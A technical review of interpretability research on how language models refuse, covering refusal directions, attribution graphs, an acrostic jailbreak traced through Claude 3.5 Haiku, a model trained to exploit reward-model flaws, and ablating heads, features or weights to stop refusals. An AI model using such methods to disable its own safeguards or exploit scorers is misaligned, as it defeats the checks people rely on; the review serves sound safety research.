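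The directions also differed when ablated. The team took prompts the model normally refused, drawn from all 11 categories, ablated one direction at a time, and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Gemma, no single category's direction removed more than 14% of refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories removed 81%. The mixed direction also removed the most refusals in Llama (70%, against at most 39% for any single category) and in Qwen (87%, against at most 74%).

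The geometry may explain this. If 11 directions all had cosines of 0.5 with each other, each would have a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. Ablating one of them would leave roughly 45% of a signal that lay along the average, which may well be enough to produce a refusal, while ablating the average would leave none. However, the study also reports that ablating the general safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety prompts and left 30–50% of them on the others. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that ablating the same direction removed only 2–14% of refusals on the mixed pool.

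Adding any of these directions produces refusals, so a researcher who tests a claim about context only by steering could confuse a direction for unanswerable questions with the one that protects against harmful requests. They would have to ablate the direction to discover the mistake.

Measures of how much two kinds of refusal share can also mislead. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* splits its two directions into a common part, halfway between them, and a part specific to each. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 out of 1, which suggests much more overlap than the original cosines of 0.70–0.79. But the length adds no information, because for two unit vectors with cosine $c$ it is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular.

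*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third comparison, between the directions for declining because a question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and because the request is unsafe. These directions were also partly shared. Three research groups, using different prompts and category definitions, have now found directions that overlap but are not identical.

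### Changing the wording of a refusal

Directions from different categories also change how a model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm and illegality.

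*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* measured this effect while holding the decision to refuse nearly constant. It contrasts two registers, or styles of refusal, in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The model tends to call dangerous requests harmful, but it tends to talk about itself as a language model when asked for its hidden instructions. Adding the harmful-versus-harmless direction while the model answered ten questions about its hidden instructions raised the frequency of safety phrases from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but it now said that revealing its guidelines could harm others.

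The phrase list included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than greater concern with harm. In the reverse experiment, the researchers added the direction for questions about the model while it answered harmful requests, which raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. The paper describes the difference between the two effects as about tenfold, but the increases were 7.8 and 2.5 phrases, a ratio of about three, and the second increase was larger relative to its starting point. The effect of safety wording on questions about the model seems real, and it also appeared in a smaller Gemma model, but it is less certain that this effect is stronger than the reverse one.

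The study also found an angle of about 75° between the two categories' directions, but some of this may come from the method and the small samples. Each direction comes from a linear classifier fitted to ten prompts of one category and ten ordinary questions. For the harmful category, the researchers also computed a difference in means from the same prompts. The two estimates should give the same direction, but they were 47° apart (a cosine of 0.68). The behavioural results are stronger evidence that the categories differ. The model refused eight of 50 harmless questions when the researchers activated one category's features and seven when they activated the other's, and the refusals matched the style of the active category. In one case it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying this could be dangerous. Random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts.

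Changes in the wording of refusals can also distort a test of how context affects refusal. If a system prompt makes the model remark that it is an AI instead of warning about harm, a count of safety phrases will fall even though the model refuses as often as before.

### Why one direction can control the work of many parts

A refusal direction can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency without being a part of the model in the way that an attention head is. Because the residual stream is a sum, the projection on $r$ is one too:

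$$r \cdot x = r \cdot x_0 + \sum_j r \cdot c_j,$$

where $x_0$ is the vector for the token itself and $c_j$ is what part $j$ has added. In the example with a projection of 4.6, one head might have contributed 0.6 and forty other parts 0.1 each. Removing that head would leave 4.0, and the model would probably still refuse. Ablating the direction removes all forty-one contributions at once. The direction is a place where a researcher can intervene on the combined output of many parts, and the success of the intervention doesn't reveal how many there were.

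Many later parts of the model also respond to the direction. Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector affects the output after it enters the residual stream. They treated the model as a network of connections, each leading from the output of one part to the input of a later one, and searched for the smallest set that reproduced the effect of steering on the token scores. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the point of entry recovered 85% of the effect, while the remaining connections on their own recovered almost none. The team calls this highly localised, but in Llama 3.2 3B it amounts to about 13,500 connections, far too many to call a refusal module.

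The study also helps explain why such different directions act alike. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues found refusal vectors by difference in means, by training on example responses, and by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other. Yet they worked through sets of connections that overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. If the category directions of Joad and colleagues also act through the same later connections, that would explain why steering with any of them produces much the same refusals.

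The signal also doesn't depend on a few particular numbers within the vector. Cheng and colleagues could set a random 40% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, nine carefully chosen entries out of 3,072 worked nearly as well as the full vector on one set of harmful prompts. This redundancy makes it easy to find something that controls refusal and hard to argue that nothing else does.

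Steering lost only 9% of its effect on average when the team kept the attention heads drawing from the same earlier tokens as in the unsteered run, but 64% when they held the copied content fixed. Steering therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy. A context that prevents a refusal may well work differently, by drawing attention away from the harmful request. Adding a refusal vector largely bypasses that step.

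Suppose a tool description lowers the projection from 4.6 to 1. Measuring the projection will show the drop, and adding 3.6 times $r$ may restore the refusal. Neither test will show which of the forty-one parts contributed less to the projection, or whether they did so because the model no longer recognised the harm.

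## Tracing refusals and a jailbreak through features

To find out why a refusal signal fell from 4.6 to 1, a researcher has to identify which parts of the model add to the signal along the refusal direction, and then what activated those parts. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers at Anthropic trace through features instead. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which shows, for one prompt, how much each feature contributed to other features and to the next token.

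### Learning the features

A sparse autoencoder learns features from a large collection of a model's activations. In the notation of Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, it converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

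Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many features active at once. It doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Given the activation (3.1, 4.2), the autoencoder might set the third feature to 5 and the others to zero. That rebuilds (3, 4) and misses (0.1, 0.2). To ablate the third feature, researchers set it to zero but add back the missed part, so the activation becomes (0.1, 0.2). Dropping the missed part as well would change the model in a way unrelated to the feature.

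A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the cross-layer version, which uses the MLP input at one layer to predict the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

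### Calculating an edge

Replacing a model's MLPs with a transcoder produces a model that behaves only roughly like the original. For each prompt, Lindsey's team corrects the replacement by using the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each earlier token, and adding back whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed and includes the transcoder's errors as error nodes. These nodes can influence features and the output, but nobody can interpret them.

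With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another's input is close to a simple multiplication. If $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $u_t$ is the input to the target feature, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times \frac{\partial u_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

The second factor, the local weight, is how much the target's input changes when the source's activation rises by one. Suppose a feature for toxic gases has an activation of 4 and an output vector of (0.6, 0.8), and a feature for harmful requests has an input vector of (0.5, 0.25). The local weight is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so the edge is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. If a feature for household products contributes −0.6 and an error node contributes 0.9, the harmful-request feature receives 2.3 in total.

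That calculation assumes both features are on the same token. If the toxic-gas feature is on an earlier token, its output can reach the target only through attention heads. Suppose one head takes 40% of what it copies from that token and passes the vector on unchanged. The local weight is then 0.2 and the edge is 0.8.

The graph treats the head's 40% attention as fixed and does not explain it. A system prompt might cut that attention to 10% and shrink the edge to 0.2. Comparing the two graphs would show the smaller edge but not what reduced the head's attention. Because context acts only through attention, this omission matters more for questions about context than for most others.

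A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune weak nodes and edges and group features with related meanings by hand. They then test the simplified account on the original model, for instance by holding a group of features at a negative multiple of its usual activation. Some of these checks cannot fail, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects on features before that layer therefore match the graph by construction. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

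### Harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. The refusal therefore depends on an inference from the combination. Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues built their graph backwards from the "I" as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

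The graph for a direct question about making a bomb shows a typical chain of steps. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those combine with features for human-assistant dialogue to activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to output "I". So the chat setting and the dangerous content both contribute to the refusal. The chat setting may not act as a switch, since the model could still refuse without its contribution.

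The team built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and ranked features by their average influence to see whether the same ones recur. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to each other. Their directions fell into several loose groups, which suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier and agrees with the work on concept cones.

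The team also estimated how features connect across prompts in general. They found features for particular harms, such as hidden access points in hacked software, upstream of a general harmful-request feature. These specific features mostly respond to ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. General features like the harmful-request one respond to many sorts of harmful request, typically inside a chat. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general representation of a harmful request.

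As further support, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a transcoder learns features that are useful for its own training data. Pretraining text contains few refusals by an assistant, so a transcoder trained on it might miss refusal features that the model has. Weng and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training is better evidence for the same view.

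Another experiment by Lindsey's team shows that fine-tuning can tie a feature closely to the chat format. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers. One feature representing those flaws was active on all 100 short messages in chat format, but on only one of the same messages without it. One of the model's exploitative habits was to add a rhyme about the task after a poem, and inhibiting this feature and related ones cut the probability of that from about 48% to 12%. Format alone can therefore activate a feature that affects behaviour. The same comparison for the harmful-request features would test whether the chat format activates them too.

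### A jailbreak that works for one sentence

Lindsey and colleagues then studied an attack that partly works on Haiku. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase and asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku writes the word, gives one sentence of instructions, and then declines to go into detail.

The graph suggests that Haiku spells the word without first representing its meaning. For each word in the phrase, features for that word and for taking initials promote an output containing the right letter. These contributions add up in the token scores, but nothing inside the model combines them into the concept of a bomb, so the features for harmful requests have nothing to respond to at this stage. The model's errors fit this account. It nearly always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it would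 go on to produce a non-word, which would be odd if it had already represented the answer.

Once the word appears in the text, later computation can use it. Features for bombs and for requests for instructions become active. But on that token, the two most plausible features for harmful requests or refusals reach only about 30% and 10% of their activation on the direct question. The graph cannot explain why they stay so low, because it records only the contributions of active features. This is a serious limitation for finding out what switched a component off. The team had to search for the candidate features separately.

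The researchers suspected that the attention heads had failed to combine "bomb" with the request to make one. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word itself. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. When they instead steered with early features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally, refusal was not the most likely response at any strength, and its probability never exceeded 6%. This contrast is good evidence that the combination matters. However, the successful intervention used ten times the activation that the feature has later in the response, so a natural level might not have been enough.

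A few words later, Haiku has itself written that it will explain how to make a bomb, and the relevant features reach about 80% of their level on the direct question. The probability that it starts a refusal there is still only about 5%. Slightly further on, it becomes vague and declines to give specifics in about 30% of possible continuations. After the first specific detail, it almost always continues to the end of the clause or sentence, seemingly because the pressure to finish grammatically outweighs the pressure to refuse.

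The model refuses in the next sentence, which begins with "However". In the graph, features for harmful requests and features that respond to the start of a new sentence together promote that word. Another group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes starting directly with "I" instead.

Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero in two ways. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and instead refused directly, as the graph predicts. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model kept complying. The features therefore seem to help the model refuse at all, but they do so by changing which tokens the heads attend to, which the graph does not show. The attack also became somewhat more effective when the response had no sentence breaks, which supports the features' importance.

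At the first word of this response, the model has not represented the harm, and halfway through the sentence it has represented the harm but continues writing. These are different failures, and Rodríguez and colleagues listed both as possibilities for tool calls. A researcher who measured harmful-request features at only one token could report either as the explanation. The account may also apply to very few prompts, because replacing one word of the phrase with another that starts with the same letter made the model refuse with high probability partway through the sentence.

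### A refusal with a different cause

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a less successful jailbreak attempt, which spells "bomb" as four separate letters instead of hiding it in a phrase. Chen and Lindsey chose this prompt as a midpoint between the acrostic and the direct question. Haiku refuses it, and they expected it to do so for the usual reason, only less firmly.

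In the graph, features for bombs fed directly into features for harmful requests, and no feature for making a bomb played a noticeable part. If so, Haiku should refuse whatever the user wanted to do with the bomb. Chen and Lindsey tested this by replacing "make" with "detect", which turns the prompt into a harmless question. Haiku still refused in almost the same words, and its reply implied that the user had asked about creating weapons. When they made the same replacement in the acrostic, Haiku answered normally. It also answers a plain question about detecting a bomb, but refuses that question when the letters are spaced out.

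So the spacing made the model more likely to refuse, which researchers would have missed if they had looked only at the refusal of the harmful version. This is also a good example of how to use a graph. The graph suggested an unexpected cause, which implied a prediction about new prompts, and testing those prompts confirmed it without any intervention on the model's internals.

The graph did not explain why spacing has this effect. One "bomb" feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it is more active on the plain question about detection, which Haiku answers, so it can't be the whole cause. Apart from that feature, tracing back from the early harmful-request features leads mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse. They looked for signs of this, such as a feature for obscured text,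 and found none.

They were better able to explain why Haiku wrongly mentioned creating weapons. According to the graph, this wording came from combining the topic of bombs with a search for something the model would refuse. When they strongly inhibited the group of features that promotes the word "bomb", the activation of the group for "making" fell to 1%, and the model instead declined to identify particular people. When they inhibited the features for refusing, the sentence ended by mentioning bomb detection, the user's actual topic. The model had begun with words of refusal, so it completed the sentence with something worth refusing. Grammar had kept the acrostic response compliant in much the same way. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore come after the decision and have little to do with what caused it.

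### Misleading labels

All these accounts depend on the names researchers give to features. Chen and Lindsey found that some features in their graph looked specific to making bombs in the published example texts but broader in a different collection of texts. The published examples came from a dataset too narrow to show what else activated these features.

They tested one such feature on short prompts of their own. A request for instructions on making a bomb activated the feature at 89% of the level of its strongest published example. A username containing the letters "bomb" reached 115%, a question about the word's slang meaning 114%, and a line of code defining a class called Bomb 90%. The feature responds to the word or the idea in almost any setting. A researcher who had labelled it "making a bomb" would have concluded from its activity that the model had recognised a harmful request.

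Prakash and colleagues tested how reliable similar labels are in Llama-3.1-8B. They assigned features to categories of harm according to which prompts activated them, then asked three people to choose categories for each feature based on its description and the texts that activated it most. The majority choice agreed with the assigned label only 13% of the time. Much of the disagreement may come from the lenient labelling rule, which counted any activation on a category's prompts. Regardless, an argument about what causes a refusal should not depend on labels from either method.

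### Searching for the smallest set

Prakash and colleagues also asked how few features they could ablate to stop a refusal. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with features roughly aligned with the model's refusal direction and discarded those that had little influence on the probability of "I" as the first word. Ablating the remaining features ended the refusal on 70% of the prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features are specifically connected to refusing.

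Across all the prompts, the search selected 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, though a single refusal need not involve all of them. Most of the features' descriptions concerned programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may be poor or that the features may encode general grammar. If the features serve general purposes, ablating them should damage other abilities too, and the loss in ordinary text prediction was indeed slightly larger than after ablating a refusal direction.

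The sets are not unique either. For Llama, the researchers used a statistical model of how pairs of features interact to find further features related to the first set. Ablating only the new features ended the refusal in 330 of 372 cases. In Gemma, it did so in eight cases, about 3%. A set can therefore be minimal, in that each feature in it seems to matter, even when ablating other features would also stop the refusal.

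On these prompts, 77 of the 110 selected features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive. Yet ablating only the active features ended the refusal on fewer prompts than ablating all the selected features did, 372 instead of about 600 in Llama and 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some features are dormant backups, which become active when others are removed. Such backups would complicate any test of necessity, because a feature that normally causes the refusal could still seem unnecessary when ablated.

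The details raise doubts about how far these backups protect against harmful requests. In Llama, 74% of them became active on fixed chat-template tokens, and 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the computation at the opening marker cannot depend on the prompt. Any feature that becomes active there must also do so for harmless requests. This activation is probably a reaction to the ablation itself, and it then affects all later tokens that attend to the marker. The evidence for real backups is stronger in Gemma, where the features became active on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues artificially activated the features on the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it. Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no".

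Repeating the search with a newly trained autoencoder might also find different features. Prakash and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A list of refusal features therefore depends on the particular autoencoder as well as on the model.

### Rerouting as a predictor of success

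If a jailbreak works by changing how features influence each other, the amount of change might predict whether it succeeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 30 pairs of prompts, each containing a harmless request and an attack. Four of the attacks succeeded.

Their measure of path rerouting takes the 20 strongest paths in the graph for the harmless prompt and multiplies the edge weights along each one. For example, a path with weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a product of 0.8. If the last weight falls to 0.2 under attack, the product falls to 0.2, a relative change of $0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75$. The measure is the average of these changes across the 20 paths. In graphs of the first six layers, it correlated with attack success at $r = 0.461$ ($p = 0.010$, 95% confidence interval 0.19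 to 0.72). The numbers of suppressed and newly appearing features and the overall difference between the graphs did not significantly predict success.

When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant ($p = 0.258$). The rerouting values for the same 30 pairs were nearly uncorrelated between the two versions (−0.06). The team attributes this to poor transcoders in the middle layers and maintains that the result for the shallow layers stands.

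The paper's own quality measurements make that hard to accept. The transcoder for the fourth layer explains only 21% of the variation in the MLP's output, the worst of all 32 layers, and the one for the sixth explains 44%. Both belong to the shallow graph, and since edges only connect neighbouring layers, every path across that graph goes through both. The paper also reports that the replacement model closely matches the original, but this depends on the error nodes. The difference between the two models' predictions averages 0.0014 on a standard measure with the error nodes and 47 without them. Because the error nodes add back everything the features fail to explain, they always restore the match, so the match is little evidence of how good the features are.

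A more basic problem with the design as a test of context is that each attack asks for something different from its harmless partner, so a change in the graph can reflect the new topic as easily as the jailbreak. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the two graphs had so little in common that measured rerouting was zero every time, although 42 of those attacks succeeded. The graphs also connect only features on the same token, so they don't show how information moves between tokens.

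Wagle and colleagues also tried to reverse the four successful attacks by ablating the three newly active features whose activation rose most in each. None of the refusals returned. They infer that attacks spread their effects over many features. This is plausible, but the three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, and a strongly active feature may have little influence on the output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it changes behaviour, so those connections would be a better basis for choosing what to ablate.

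The paper therefore has little support for its conclusion that jailbreaks bypass safety features while leaving them active. The main evidence is that the number of suppressed features did not predict four successes. That number was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs, and it included any feature whose activity fell, whether or not the feature was related to safety.

### The move away from full decomposition

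Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even these accounts are partial. For unfamiliar names, the example closest to a context switch, they had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan. The circuit probably exists, but other mechanisms must also affect whether the model answers.

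Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and to descriptions at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them increasingly need to read their activations. Another is that Claude and other systems have behaved in unwanted ways in a growing number of incidents, and investigators often need to know which features of the context drove a model's decision.

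Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda describes a case study in which attempts at near-complete reverse-engineering were useless, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. The same calculation yields a refusal direction. It is quick, but a direction from a single pair of prompts is especially likely to reflect their wording, as Noël's measurements show.

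These are decisions about where to focus research, and they do not refute the earlier findings. Anthropic's June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Newer methods often address narrower questions. The Jacobian lens, for example, which the October issue (2026) improves on, reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer without mapping the features that produced them.

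Some researchers still think a fuller account is possible by a different route. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that researchers can study most neurons directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and some of his main evidence comes from image models. If he is right about language models, researchers could trace a refusal through the network's own neurons without being stopped by error nodes, but they would still need to explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens.

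## Narrowing refusal to heads, neurons or experts, and checking the result

Attribution graphs treat each attention head's pattern as given, so they can't show whether a refusal depends on a particular head. Disabling heads is a more direct test. Llama-2-7b-chat, a common test model, has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers). Generating and judging full answers with each head disabled in turn would be slow, so researchers first score the heads by a faster measure.

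### Scoring heads by disabling them

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ran each harmful request $q$ once with the model intact and once with head $h$ disabled. Their score, called Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score), measures how much the probabilities of the next token differ between the two runs:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{p_{-h}(t)},$$

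where $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model and $p_{-h}(t)$ its probability without the head. Suppose the intact model starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. If disabling a head makes both equally likely, the head scores $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If disabling another head raises the probability of refusal to 0.99, that head scores 0.14, although the model now refuses more firmly.

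The score therefore measures the size of a change but not its direction. Zhou and colleagues reason that a model that nearly always refuses can hardly shift towards anything but compliance. But it could also switch from one refusal opening to another, so the top-scoring heads still have to be tested on full answers. The team estimates that computing the scores takes about 6 GPU hours, compared with about 850 for generating full answers.

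They disabled heads in two ways. The first method shrank what the head copies almost to zero, so that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The second made the head attend equally to every token so far, so that it still writes to the stream, but only an average over those tokens.

For each request, Zhou and colleagues flattened the head with the highest score on that request. The share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b, another model trained from the Llama 2 base. Choosing a new head for every request doesn't show that any one head matters in general, so they also devised a score for a whole set of prompts. It measures how far the main directions of variation in the final-layer activations, taken across all the harmful prompts, rotate when a head is disabled. Flattening the single highest-scoring head raised the share of harmful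 answers by 63 percentage points on one test set and 58 on another.

Heads may also work in groups. Testing every group of five heads out of 1,024 would take about nine trillion tests, so the team's search algorithm, Sahara, starts with the highest-scoring head and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. This takes only about 5,000 tests. The effect peaked at around three heads. With larger groups, the model began to write nonsense, which the team counted as a failure to produce a harmful answer.

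The result depends heavily on how the head is disabled. Across groups of one to five heads chosen for a whole test set, flattening their attention raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 68 points on one set and 63 on the other, while shrinking their output raised it by 2 and 0. The two methods also picked almost entirely different heads. Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads matter because of the information they extract from the prompt.

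Another explanation is that the flattened head's output disrupts later layers. A head that normally attends to a few tokens never outputs an average of the whole prompt, so later layers may not process one correctly. In that case the experiment shows only that unusual output from a head reduces refusal, not that refusal depends on the head's normal output.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that refusal training is stored in these heads. When the team replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, which had not been trained to refuse, the chat model remained nearly as safe. Training probably changed other parts of the model to use information that the heads already supplied. Removing a head can therefore stop refusal even if the ability to refuse is stored elsewhere, just as cutting the optic nerve stops a person from reading.

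### Scoring heads by what they write

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored heads by how much each one writes along the refusal direction $r$. If $O_h$ is the output of head $h$ at the last token of the prompt, the score is

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

This score is the absolute value of one term in the sum that makes up a model's projection on the refusal direction. Taking the absolute value is an odd choice, because a head that writes −0.6 along the direction scores as high as one that writes 0.6, although removing the first should make the model more likely to refuse.

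For each of 50 harmful prompts, the team ranked the heads and disabled the top ones. Disabling a moderate number substantially increased harmful answers in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The top-ranked heads were largely the same for every prompt, and most were in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mainly in the early layers.

Both findings could be correct, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose an early head writes only 0.1 along the refusal direction, but ten later heads each write 0.3 because of what it passes on to them. Huang's score counts only what each head writes directly, so it ranks the early head below the other ten. A score based on disabling heads also counts the effect on later heads, so it ranks the early head first, since disabling it could reduce the total written along the refusal direction by up to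 3.1.

Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals, so it is also not very surprising that removing the heads that write most along it stops some. The new information is how many heads this takes. Huang and colleagues show Llama 3 giving a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, which is a small share (about 5%) but far more than a single head.

The team then tried to spread refusal over more heads. They trained each model further on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, with a random half of the heads disabled at each step, and on its own answers to harmless instructions, with all heads working. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the team disabled heads. Three families of jailbreak had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time against the original models, partly by weakening their top heads. They now succeeded at most 2% of the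 time against three of the models and up to 21% of the time against Qwen2. The models refused about as many harmless requests as before.

The main comparison, though, is with the original models rather than with models given the same extra training without disabled heads, so some of the gain may come from the additional examples of refusal. The ablation results are better evidence that training can determine how concentrated refusal is. A finding that refusal depends on a few heads therefore applies to one trained model and needs checking again after every round of training. Spreading refusal over many heads also wouldn't protect it from a context that affects something they all rely on, such as how clearly the model represents the request.

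### Why removing heads can seem to do nothing

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt in each of three models. This reversed at most one refusal per model.

The difference is probably due partly to the choice of heads. A head can attend closely to a system prompt to copy its language or format, and models can refuse harmful requests without any system prompt. How the heads are disabled matters too, since zeroing them also had almost no effect in Zhou's experiment on whole test sets.

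Heads that contribute to refusal can seem unimportant if the model has more of the signal than it needs. Suppose a model refuses whenever its projection on the refusal direction is at least 3. Heads A and B each add 2 and everything else adds 1, for a total of 5. Removing either head leaves 3, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves 1, and it complies. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters, and a search that adds heads one by one may overlook the pair for the same reason.

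In self-repair, unlike in that example, the remaining parts change what they do when a component is removed. Suppose A adds 3, everything else adds 1, and a third head, C, adds nothing. Once A is gone, C starts to add 2, which raises the total from 1 to 3. No measurement of the intact model would single out C, because it plays no part in the original refusal. The dormant features that Prakash and colleagues found may be backups of this kind, at least in Gemma.

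Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer. If removing a head shortens the residual vector from a length of 10 to 8, rescaling makes the remaining contributions 25% larger than before. A researcher can distinguish self-repair from simple redundancy by recording what the other components contribute before and after the ablation.

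An ablation that leaves refusals intact therefore shows that the model can refuse without the component, but not that it normally does. If a tool description in the context silenced head A, head C might compensate just as it does after an ablation, and the model would still refuse. But if the tool description also affected C, the model would not refuse. A researcher can't tell which would happen by removing A alone.

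### Weights and neurons

In an influential early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama 2 chat models for its importance to safe responses and, separately, for its importance to ordinary answers. Removing weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second, about 3% of the total, badly damaged refusal but did little harm to other abilities.

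Subtracting one ranking from the other was useful because many weights that matter for refusing also matter for writing any sentence. Wei and colleagues found safety-critical weights that the model's refusals depended on, but when they froze these weights, further training could still undo the refusals by changing other weights.

Zhou and colleagues note that, compared with this approach, they altered only 0.018% of the model's weights, in three heads, for a similar effect. This is better evidence that the edit was small than that refusal is localised, because changing a few weights in an early head can alter what every later layer receives.

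*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined neurons as units of explanation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts on every forward pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but it only had to distinguish activating passages from random text, which is an easy test.

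Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, most of which had some connection to the fact. If refusals are like facts in this way, researchers may be able to interpret the neurons behind a refusal but still not find a small set that controls it.

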